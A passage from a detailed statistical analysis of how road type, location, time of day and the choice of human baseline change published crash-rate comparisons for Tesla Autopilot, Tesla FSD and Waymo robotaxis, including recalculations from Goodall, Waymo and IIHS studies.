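Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. It is 22% both on freeways and elsewhere, and would stay 22% for any other standard mix, because the method gives both groups the same ratio. The method therefore cannot show whether Autopilot is good on freeways and bad in towns. The calculation compares two observed-to-expected ratios, although its last step looks like direct standardization. Such a comparison can put two groups in the wrong order, and Goodall had no crash data by road type to check whether it did so here.

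The adjusted rate of 38.6 is also a poor forecast of how Autopilot would do on an ordinary mix of roads, because about 84% of the rate comes from the estimate for non-freeway roads, where Autopilot did only 7% of its driving.

The 10% average covers quarters that varied widely. Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the comparison group's in two quarters of 2019, by 7% and 9%, and 32% lower in the first quarter of 2020. Its average advantage was about 2% up to the end of 2019 and 19% after that. Autopilot may have improved, but Goodall applied freeway shares from early 2018 to every quarter, so a change in where people drove, for example during the pandemic, would also look like a change in safety. Tesla published no totals for crashes or miles, so nobody outside the company could calculate the sampling error.

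### How much depends on the borrowed numbers

If roads other than freeways had 2.3 times the freeway crash rate instead of 2.01, Autopilot's average advantage would disappear. That leaves very little margin for error in a ratio that comes from different drivers in different cars.

The ratio of 2.01 may not be the right one. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall thought that severe and police-reportable crashes together were the closest match in SHRP 2, partly because Tesla said its definition covered nearly any crash above about 12 mph. But SHRP 2 recorded 668 of those crashes per 100 million miles, while Tesla's comparison group had only about 49. The SHRP 2 rate for crashes with an airbag deployment was 27, which is much closer to Tesla's figure, and those crashes were slightly *more* frequent on freeways. However, the study covered only about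 34 million miles, so a rate of 27 represents about nine crashes, too few to give a reliable ratio.

Tesla has since published its own figures by road type. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many airbag-type crashes per mile off the highway as on it. Repeating Goodall's calculation with this and other plausible inputs gives quite different answers.

| Inputs | Autopilot's average crash rate against active safety only |
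|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43% lower |
| Goodall's inputs | 10% lower |
| Ratio of 0.9, from airbag crashes in SHRP 2 | 47% lower |
| Ratio of 3.5, from manually driven Teslas in 2025 | 34% higher |
| 81% of Autopilot miles on freeways, not 93% | 19% lower |
| 46% of the comparison group's miles on freeways, not 30% | 18% lower |
| Ratio of 3.5 and 46% together | 14% higher |

The changes to the freeway shares matter because the original shares come from so few cars. Those cars drove 323,384 miles, many of them around Boston, before Tesla published its first safety report. Goodall defended the 93% by citing studies of similar systems in other cars, where 81% to 99% of use was on freeways. He had less support for the 30%. In 2025, 46% of the miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features were on highways.

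Treating every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway adds another error, since some of these roads have junctions and oncoming traffic. Tesla's highway class includes only limited-access roads. If we count its next class, arterial roads, as freeways too, the last row of the table changes from 14% higher to 3% lower. Road type probably explained most of Autopilot's apparent advantage, and we probably cannot tell from the data whether any advantage remains after adjusting for it.

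Better estimates of freeway shares would still not account for drivers switching Autopilot off during a freeway trip. Goodall cites a study which found that Tesla drivers often did so to change lanes or prepare for an exit, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributed a crash to Autopilot if it had been on within the previous five seconds. If a driver took over earlier than that, the difficult stretch and any crash on it counted as driving without Autopilot. Some assistance features also do not work in rain or snow. Autopilot's freeway miles may therefore have been easier than freeway miles driven without it, in which case even the 10% figure overstates its advantage.

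### The age of the drivers

Goodall adjusted separately for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Fewer than 1% of them were under 25, compared with 12% of US license holders. Based on the SHRP 2 crash rates for each age group, the owners would have 617 crashes per 100 million miles and all license holders would have 685. Tesla's rates would therefore be about 11% higher if its drivers had the same mix of ages as all license holders.

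The age correction does not affect the 10% advantage. Goodall had one age distribution for all owners, so the correction raises both groups' rates in the same proportion. It would matter for comparisons with the general public, but he considered those impossible because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

### Tesla's revision of January 2023

In early January 2023, Tesla replaced the figures in its old reports. It said it had found double-counted crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, with and without active safety features, into one.

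Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, compared Tesla's old and revised rates. The Autopilot rates changed by between −10.8% and +12.7%, with an average of −3.6%. The merged category's new rate was higher than both of the old rates it replaced in seven of the eleven quarters where both were available, so Tesla must have reclassified or removed some crashes or miles as well as combining the categories.

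In the second quarter of 2020, the new rate of 61.3 did lie between the old rates of 44.1 with active safety features and 64.1 without. For 61.3 to be a weighted average of the two, 86% of the miles must have been driven without active safety features. Yet Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and a survey of cars brought in for service found 93% of such systems switched on. Goodall considered several explanations, including different rules for when a feature counts as active, but could not settle on one.

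The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the adjustment for roads. In the original figures for the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 51% lower than that of other Teslas with active safety features, while in the revised figures it was 79% lower than that of other Teslas.

Tesla kept publishing Autopilot figures without splitting them by road type. In the second quarter of 2025, it reported 6.69 million miles between crashes with Autopilot, down from 6.88 million a year earlier. Electrek (2025), an electric-car news site, presented this as a decline in safety. Using Goodall's ratio, a rise in the non-freeway share from 7% to 10% would be enough to explain the whole drop.

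### Full Self-Driving, road by road

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets and still needs a driver who watches the road. An early comparison, described in The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), separated road types only for FSD. Tesla compared FSD's non-highway accident rate, 0.31 per million miles, with an average of 1.53 for US vehicles in general.

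Since November 2025, Tesla's FSD safety report has separated highway from non-highway driving for every group. *Article 39*, a page of evidence for Tesla's application for approval in Europe, gives miles and crashes for four classes of road. The table shows major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, in North America from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features.

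| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | FSD lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |
| All roads (crude) | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |

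These figures allow direct standardization without data from other sources. At the manual group's mix of roads, FSD's rate would be 0.262 per million miles, or 48% lower than the manual rate. Using FSD's own mix as the standard gives 49%. Road type therefore explains some of the crude 61% advantage, but much less than in Goodall's study, and FSD had the lower rate on every class of road. With 382 FSD collisions in the data, chance cannot plausibly explain the remaining advantage.

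Tesla has much less data from Europe. EVwire reports a headline claim that FSD was 4.1 times safer than manual driving there. Highways made up 64% of the kilometers driven with FSD and 45% of those driven manually. At the manual group's collision rates for highways and other roads, we would expect about 40.5 collisions over the FSD distance, but there were 12. Adjusted for road type, FSD was 3.4 times safer, though with so few collisions the figure could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

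The mix also changes over time. FSD's crude rate of major collisions in North America fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025, while the non-highway share of its miles rose from 32% to 37%. With the 2025 mix in both years, the rate would have fallen by 29%, so the crude figures understated the improvement. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports a more recent decline in miles per collision. It also reports that the non-highway share in Tesla's reports rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, which may explain part of the decline. If FSD's highway and non-highway rates had stayed at their 2025 levels, that shift alone would have raised the crude rate by about 7%, so a larger rise would need another explanation.

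### The "U.S. average"

Tesla's best-known claims, such as seven times fewer major collisions, compare FSD with a "U.S. average" instead of with other Teslas. Tesla calculates this average from government estimates of total miles driven and of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car was towed. Those sources have no suitable split by road type, so Tesla divides the highway and non-highway crash rates of its own manually driven cars by their overall rate, and applies the resulting ratios to the national average.

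This is the same method Goodall used, but with the borrowing in the opposite direction. It has the same weakness, because it assumes the pattern among Tesla drivers holds for everyone else. The highway and non-highway comparisons with the "U.S. average" also use the same national number, so any error in it affects both.

In a letter published by Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal objected that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with a broader category of towed vehicles, although federal data on airbag deployments exist. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. The average US car is more than twelve years old and often lacks safety features that are now standard, so the safety researcher Koopman (2025) argues in *New Tesla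 FSD safety data* that the right comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have those features. That comparison reduces the advantage in Tesla's highway figures from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

### What the road classes leave out

Comparing FSD with other Teslas avoids most of these problems, but the miles within each road class may still differ. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, and that all of these may influence when drivers turn FSD on. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and is also hard for human drivers. He adds that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in places with better roads.

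The cars may also differ, because Tesla's FSD figures cover only cars with its Hardware 4 computer, and the manual group does not appear to have that restriction. In a separate study of lane changes, Tesla used matching cars whose owners had all opted in to FSD. Restricting the collision data in the same way would remove some of the differences between owners and vehicles, but not the differences between trips driven with FSD and trips driven manually.

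These differences would explain the whole adjusted advantage only if manual miles were about 1.9 times as dangerous as FSD miles on the same class of road. That is a large gap for weather, traffic, drivers and cars to produce, but it is possible, given that the manual collision rate is almost five times as high on local roads as on highways. Koopman concluded from the November 2025 report that FSD might or might not be more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. The later figures for four road classes make it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but they do not rule it out.

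The way Tesla assigns crashes could also affect the comparison. It still counts a crash under FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires companies to report crashes if the system was on within 30 seconds. Suppose that 100 of the manual group's 12,668 collisions happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was switched off. Moving them to FSD would raise its rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Koopman also knows of several fatal crashes that destroyed the equipment meant to send Tesla the data.

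Outsiders cannot check these possibilities with NHTSA's data, because it collects crash reports but not the miles driven. In June 2026, Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to require companies to disclose mileage, road types and operating conditions.

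## Waymo against human drivers: matching the place and the hour

Waymo runs robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its system drives the whole trip, so comparing it with human drivers avoids one problem with Tesla's figures, which is that drivers could switch the system off before a difficult stretch of road. Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive in each city.

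The harder part is finding a fair human benchmark, the crash rate to compare the cars with. People often hail robotaxis in crowded districts late at night, but they do most of their own driving by day, much of it on quieter streets. Waymo's researchers matched the benchmark to the robotaxis' driving in three stages, first by county and type of road, then by part of the city, and finally by hour and day of the week.

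### County, road and vehicle

Several early studies compared self-driving cars with the crash rate for the whole United States. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, instead used police reports to calculate human crash rates for the areas where driverless services operated. Their 2023 benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets (all roads except freeways) because Waymo's cars then drove almost entirely on them.

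The two rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, US police reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A collision between a Waymo car and somebody else's car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's record, so the right comparison is with 3.3. If Waymo's rate were compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

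In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the county benchmarks to 7.14 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Waymo uses "rider-only" for miles with no human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is aboard. The cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. Over the miles studied, that is about three crashes, compared with about twenty at the human rate. One more crash would have made the reduction 80%, the figure that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) quotes from the published version.

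A later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and separates eleven types of crash. By then the researchers no longer relied on county averages alone.

### Cell by cell

A county average is a poor benchmark if robotaxis and human drivers use different parts of the county. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore divided the map into cells of about half a square mile. They estimated the human crash rate in each cell from police reports and federal traffic data for surface streets, and averaged the rates using Waymo's miles as weights:

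dynamic benchmark = Σ (mₛ × λₛ) / Σ mₛ

where λₛ is the human crash rate in cell s and mₛ is the number of miles Waymo drove there. The benchmark is "dynamic" because it changes when Waymo's driving moves.

This is indirect standardization, with human drivers as the reference group. The numerator of the dynamic benchmark is the expected number of crashes over Waymo's miles, so dividing Waymo's crash rate by the benchmark gives the observed-to-expected ratio. Waymo's "82% fewer crashes" corresponds to a ratio of 0.18.

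The direct method would hardly work here, because it needs Waymo's crash rate in every cell. San Francisco has roughly a hundred cells, and Waymo had driven 5.9 million miles there by June 2024. Even at human crash rates, that distance would produce only about one police-reported crash for every two cells. Human drivers have far more crashes per cell, and chance errors in the human rates for individual cells tend to cancel when we add up the expected crashes.

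In San Francisco, the human rate of police-reported crashes rises from 5.86 per million miles for the county as a whole to 8.08 when weighted by Waymo's mix of cells. Robotaxis that crashed as often as people do on the same streets would therefore have looked 38% worse than the county's average driver. In Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, the human rate rises less, from 4.31 to 4.91.

Chen and colleagues calculated a separate multiplier for each kind of crash, using 21.9 million rider-only miles.

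| Dynamic benchmark divided by county benchmark | San Francisco | Maricopa County | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Los Angeles shows why a city needs a separate multiplier for each level of crash severity. Waymo drove in parts of the county where people crash more often than average but don't have serious crashes more often. Applying the injury multiplier of 1.34 to serious crashes would have wrongly raised that benchmark by about a third. The fatal-crash multiplier of 0.93 is based on few deaths, and its 90% interval of 0.72 to 1.15 is compatible with no adjustment or a moderate one in either direction.

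These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they account for chance in the number of human crashes but not for errors in the traffic estimates. The federal data lack street-by-street counts for many local roads. A cell with a lot of uncounted local traffic will appear to have a higher crash rate than it does, and whether this helps or hurts Waymo in the comparison depends on how much it drives in such cells.

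### A benchmark that moves with the service

Waymo's first 100,000 rider-only miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a district in the southwest where people crash less often than elsewhere in the city, so the multiplier started below 1. As Waymo expanded across the city and drove a large share of its miles in the busy northeast, the multiplier rose above 1. It had levelled off by mid-2024.

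A fixed benchmark would have distorted the trend. Suppose that Waymo's cars always had half as many crashes as human drivers in the same cells, and that the multiplier rose from 0.9 (an invented starting value) to 1.38. Against the county average, the cars would have appeared 55% safer at first and only 31% safer later. Only the streets they drove on would have changed, but anyone following the crude figures would have concluded that the software was getting worse or could not cope with the city center.

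Where a company drives can also change when it replaces its vehicles. Waymo's Chrysler Pacificas drove 909,000 rider-only miles in Arizona, all in the suburb of Chandler, before the company retired them in May 2023. Its Jaguars covered a larger area that included downtown Phoenix. The multiplier for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for the Pacificas and 1.14 for the Jaguars, so with equally good driving we would expect the Jaguars to have about 13% more of these crashes per mile. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend adjusting for this whenever researchers compare versions of a driving system (*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*).

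Changing the benchmark can create a false trend. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), the company added the cell adjustment to its public safety page in October 2024. This raised the human rates for all cities combined by 18% for airbag crashes, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injury crashes. A 70% reduction in injury crashes under the old benchmark would have become a 77% reduction under the new one, with no change in the driving. The new benchmark is better, but readers cannot measure progress by comparing percentages from before and after the switch.

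### Adjusting for the hour

Chen and colleagues also wanted to match the time of day, but the federal traffic data give only annual averages. For San Francisco, they found a local estimate of 2016 traffic for five parts of the day and combined it with police-reported crashes from the same year. In the table, a relative crash rate of 1 is the average for the whole day.

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate | Waymo's share × relative rate |
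|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am–6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 | 0.07 |
| 6 am–9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 9 am–3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 3:30 pm–6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| 6:30 pm–3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Whole day | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.08 |

People driving at the same hours as Waymo would therefore have had about 1.08 times the average rate of police-reported crashes. Chen and colleagues give 1.07, and the difference comes from rounding in the table. Their multipliers are 1.05 for injury crashes, 1.16 for airbag crashes, 1.12 for serious or fatal injuries, and 0.98 for fatal crashes, though the last has a wide margin of error.

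These multipliers are all smaller than the corresponding ones for place, except those for fatal crashes, which are too uncertain to compare. But the time windows are broad, and the last one groups people driving home at 7 pm with people leaving bars at 2 am. If Waymo drove a larger share of its miles late in that window than human drivers did, a multiplier based on the whole window would be too low.

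Nor can we simply multiply the adjustments for place and time. Imagine a city with these figures:

| | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown, day | 35% | 40% | 4 |
| Downtown, night | 5% | 30% | 12 |
| Suburbs, day | 55% | 25% | 2 |
| Suburbs, night | 5% | 5% | 2 |

Adjusting only for place raises the human benchmark by a factor of 1.28, and adjusting only for time raises it by 1.33. Multiplying the two gives 1.70, but adjusting for all four strata gives 1.81, because the robotaxis drive mostly in the one combination of place and time that is especially dangerous. With other numbers, the product could be too high instead of too low. Chen and colleagues had no human traffic data broken down by both place and time, which they list as a limitation.

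### Place and time together

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later filled this gap with hourly traffic data from the company Inrix. They compared human crashes in 2023 with Waymo's crashes over 127 million rider-only miles up to September 2025, in the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Between midnight and 4 am, human drivers crashed 2.0 to 4.8 times as often per mile as the overall average on weekdays, and 2.7 to 6.2 times as often at weekends, depending on the county and kind of crash. These hours contain 1.5% of human miles, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), so they have little influence on an ordinary human average. Waymo drove about four times as large a share of its miles in these hours.

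Giving human drivers Waymo's mix of places and times raised the benchmarks by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate against the matched benchmark | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% |

Without the matching, the 82% would have been between 69% and 75%. Waymo would still have looked much safer, because the ratio was low enough to stay low after a correction of this size.

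The number of crashes avoided is more sensitive to the adjustment than the percentage reduction is. Waymo estimates that it avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am. With an 82% reduction, this implies about 440 expected crashes and 80 actual ones. The unmatched benchmark would give only about 260 to 310 expected crashes, reducing the number avoided to between 180 and 230. The adjustment therefore accounts for up to half of the crashes Waymo says it avoided, but changes the percentage reduction by only 7 to 13 points.

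Waymo's rate of injury and airbag crashes was significantly lower than that of human drivers in every time period studied, so no reweighting of those periods could give human drivers the lower rate on the same data. For serious injuries, the difference was statistically significant only between midnight and 4 am and on weekdays between 8 pm and midnight. The lack of significance in other periods is expected with so few crashes.

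Part of the night-time peak comes from drunk and tired drivers, and whether they belong in the benchmark depends on the question. If we want to compare robotaxis with the people who now drive on those streets at that hour, we should include drunk drivers, because drunkenness is a feature of the driver rather than the trip, and we are comparing drivers. For someone choosing at 2 am between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver, the matched benchmark probably exaggerates Waymo's advantage.

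### The figures to June 2026

Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, through June 2026, in an update announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026). Across all cities, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. They had about 3 crashes of that last kind, compared with 58 expected at human rates.

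The page matches on county, vehicle type, road type and map cell, but not on time of day, because its traffic data are still annual averages. Waymo drives more at night than most people do, so this omission probably makes the benchmark too low. The 82% for injuries equals the result at 127 million miles, but it comes from a less complete adjustment and a longer period, so the equal figures do not show that performance stayed the same.

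The next table converts each city's results back into crash counts. The expected crashes are the benchmark multiplied by Waymo's miles, and the actual crashes are calculated from the percentage reductions.

| Injury crashes | Million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Expected crashes | Actual crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 71% |
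| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected crashes. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%. If Waymo doubled its miles there and nothing else changed, the overall reduction would rise to 85%. The overall reduction therefore depends on the mix of cities, and will change as Waymo grows faster in some than in others.

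Waymo's own crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, although its reduction relative to the human benchmark is larger there (90% versus 71%). The percentages differ mainly because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco, so they don't show that Waymo drives better there.

Waymo also breaks the results down by type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from the benchmark. This breakdown is useful for finding weaknesses, but we should not standardize for crash type, because it depends partly on how the cars drive.

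### What may still differ

A cell of half a square mile can contain both a six-lane road and a quiet side street. The benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars use the busier streets more than other drivers do, and too high if they avoid the worst junctions. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large cells because police reports often give imprecise locations. They note that coarse cells generally pull the dynamic benchmark back towards the county average.

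Weather may bias the comparison in Waymo's favor. Its cars drive in ordinary rain and fog but stop operating when rain, fog or blowing sand passes certain thresholds, while the human benchmark includes crashes in such weather. Nobody can correct for this, because the traffic data do not show how many miles people drive in severe weather. The effect is probably small in the cities Waymo has served so far. If 1% of human miles were in such weather and people crashed three times as often per mile in it, the benchmark would be about 2% too high.

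Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, so there are fewer people in the car to be injured. Waymo accepts that this may lower its rate of injury crashes, but points out that its injury figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of the advantage.

The study of 127 million Waymo miles used human crashes from 2023 only, although many of those miles were driven later. If human driving has become safer since then, the benchmark is somewhat out of date.

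The human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to explain the whole 82%, whereas a factor of 1.9 would have been enough for Tesla's system. Side streets, bad weather and a year or two of change seem unlikely to add up to anything like 5.6, especially as the missing adjustment for time of day would push in the other direction. The exact percentage is much less certain, because the interval around it covers chance but not the choices of cells, counties and crash definitions.

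Waymo employs all the people who made those choices, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Scanlon and colleagues themselves warn in their paper on scientific consensus that a large amount of data makes it easier to pick favorable results, and they call for independent oversight. Waymo already publishes its miles and the human crashes for each cell, so other researchers can recalculate the benchmark. It also thanks two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, whose questions led to some of the October 2024 changes. An outside study, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes.

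However, the files for each cell do not divide Waymo's miles by hour, so outsiders can use them to check the adjustment for place but not the one for time, the step that pushed the benchmark highest. Publishing miles by cell and by a few periods of the day would let outsiders check both, and would probably reveal little about individual trips.

### Freeways change the mix again

Waymo has started carrying passengers on freeways in California and Arizona, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes. Its safety page still concentrates on surface streets because the company has few freeway miles so far. Waymo plans to report freeways and surface streets separately once it has enough data.

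Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, prepared human benchmarks for this in five urban areas. Human drivers had 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the area. This range includes both 2.01, the ratio Goodall borrowed for his Tesla calculation, and 2.3, the ratio at which Autopilot's advantage disappeared. This is another reason to measure the ratio locally rather than borrow it.

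Suppose Waymo's cars in Phoenix had half the human injury-crash rate on both surface streets and freeways. The human benchmark is 1.95 crashes per million miles on surface streets, according to the safety page, and 0.7 on freeways, according to Scanlon and colleagues. With no freeway driving, Waymo's rate would be 0.98. If freeways made up 30% of its miles, the rate would fall 19% to 0.79 without any improvement in driving. Compared with the surface-street benchmark, the cars would look 60% safer instead of 50%. A benchmark with the same 30% of freeway miles would be 1.58, and compared with that, the cars would again be 50% safer.

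A human crash rate averaged over all roads is too high for freeways and too low for surface streets, so it overstates Waymo's advantage on freeways and understates it on surface streets. The two errors cancel only if Waymo drives the same share of its miles on freeways as humans do.

Freeway benchmarks have to be local too, since people in Atlanta had nearly 3.5 times as many injury crashes per freeway mile as people in Phoenix. Waymo reports that drivers on surface streets were involved in 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile in Memphis as in Boston. A national average would be about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the fatal crash rate across the 50 largest urban areas was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as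 on freeways, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in the daytime.

Comparisons on safer roads also take longer, because there are fewer crashes to count. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that if Waymo's cars had 75% fewer police-reported crashes on freeways than human drivers, 1.8 to 6.5 million freeway miles would normally be enough to show a difference. Detecting the same reduction in fatal crashes would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles, several times the distance Waymo's cars have driven on all roads so far.

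## Outside checks on robotaxi safety: how the human baseline changes the answer

Waymo's own researchers built the benchmarks behind most of the robotaxi figures so far, so an outside study is a useful check. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of the 81% reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier. The study also found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of all severities per mile than human drivers in the same four urban areas.

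Adjusting for the mix of cities hardly changes the robotaxis' 68% advantage, but changing the definition of a crash can turn it into a large disadvantage. The result for San Francisco depends heavily on which human drivers we compare the robotaxis with.

### 64 crashes in 50 million miles

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat between 2021 and 2024, none of them on freeways. People drove about 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in the same areas and years. Teoh and colleagues took data on human drivers' crashes from police databases in Arizona, California and Texas, and human mileage from federal statistics. They took data on Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must send to the regulator, NHTSA, and its mileage from Waymo itself.

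| 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.202 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.030 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.170 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 49.957 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

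The Austin result means very little because it is based on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three it would have been 55% higher. The overall result is much more certain, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% below the human rate.

### Adjusting for the mix of cities

The 68% figure compares two crude rates based on very different mixes of cities. Los Angeles accounts for 10% of Waymo's miles and 41% of the human miles, San Francisco for 32% and 12%, and Phoenix for 56% and 43%. The human crash rate in Phoenix is also almost twice the rate in San Francisco. The crude comparison can mislead because both the mix of cities and the crash rates between cities differ.

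Teoh and colleagues did not standardize for city, but they published the counts needed to do it. The standardized figures that follow are new calculations from their data.

For the indirect method, we apply the human rate in each city to Waymo's miles there:

- Phoenix: 28.202 × 4.635 = 130.7 expected crashes
- San Francisco: 16.030 × 2.398 = 38.4
- Los Angeles: 5.170 × 4.012 = 20.7
- Austin: 0.555 × 3.479 = 1.9

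Human drivers would have had about 191.8 crashes over Waymo's miles. Waymo had 64, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.334.

For the direct method, we apply Waymo's rate in each city to the human mix of cities:

0.429 × 1.10 + 0.121 × 1.56 + 0.408 × 1.16 + 0.043 × 3.60 = 1.29 crashes per million miles

Dividing by the human rate of 4.06 gives a ratio of 0.317.

| Method | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | Reduction |
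|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.315 | 68% |
| Indirect, by city | 0.334 | 67% |
| Direct, by city | 0.317 | 68% |

The adjustment makes so little difference because the mixes differ most in Los Angeles, where the human rate of 4.01 crashes per million miles is almost the same as the average for all four areas. Giving that city more or less weight therefore barely moves the average. Waymo's extra miles in San Francisco lower the expected rate, but its extra miles in Phoenix partly offset that. With Waymo's mix of cities, the human rate would have been 3.84 instead of 4.06.

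Waymo's rates in the three larger markets are fairly close together, so their weights have little effect on the direct calculation. But Austin's two crashes supply 12% of Waymo's standardized rate, though Austin had only 1% of Waymo's miles. The direct ratio would have been 0.28 with no crashes in Austin and 0.35 with four. Over the same range, the indirect ratio would have stayed between 0.32 and 0.34.

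We can also match the years, since Waymo drove 80% of its miles in 2024 and human drivers drove 39% of theirs that year. Using a separate human rate for each city and year gives 205.7 expected crashes and a ratio of 0.311, again close to the crude figure.

The yearly figures show a problem with the human mileage. Between 2023 and 2024, the federal mileage estimate fell by 18% for Phoenix and rose by 29% for San Francisco, although crashes in each area changed by less than 5%. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate is 27% lower than the human rate when the two are matched by year, but it would be 43% lower if the 2023 human rate were also used for 2024. The errors in the two cities are in opposite directions, so the overall result is more reliable than either city's.

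### Which San Francisco?

Adjusting by city cannot correct for differences within a city. The study's human rate of 2.40 for San Francisco covers the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places across the bay. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. Its researchers put the human rate there at 5.86 for the whole county, and at 8.08 after weighting by where Waymo's cars drove. The next table compares each baseline with the same Waymo rate of 1.56.

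| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urbanized area (IIHS) | 2.40 | 35% lower |
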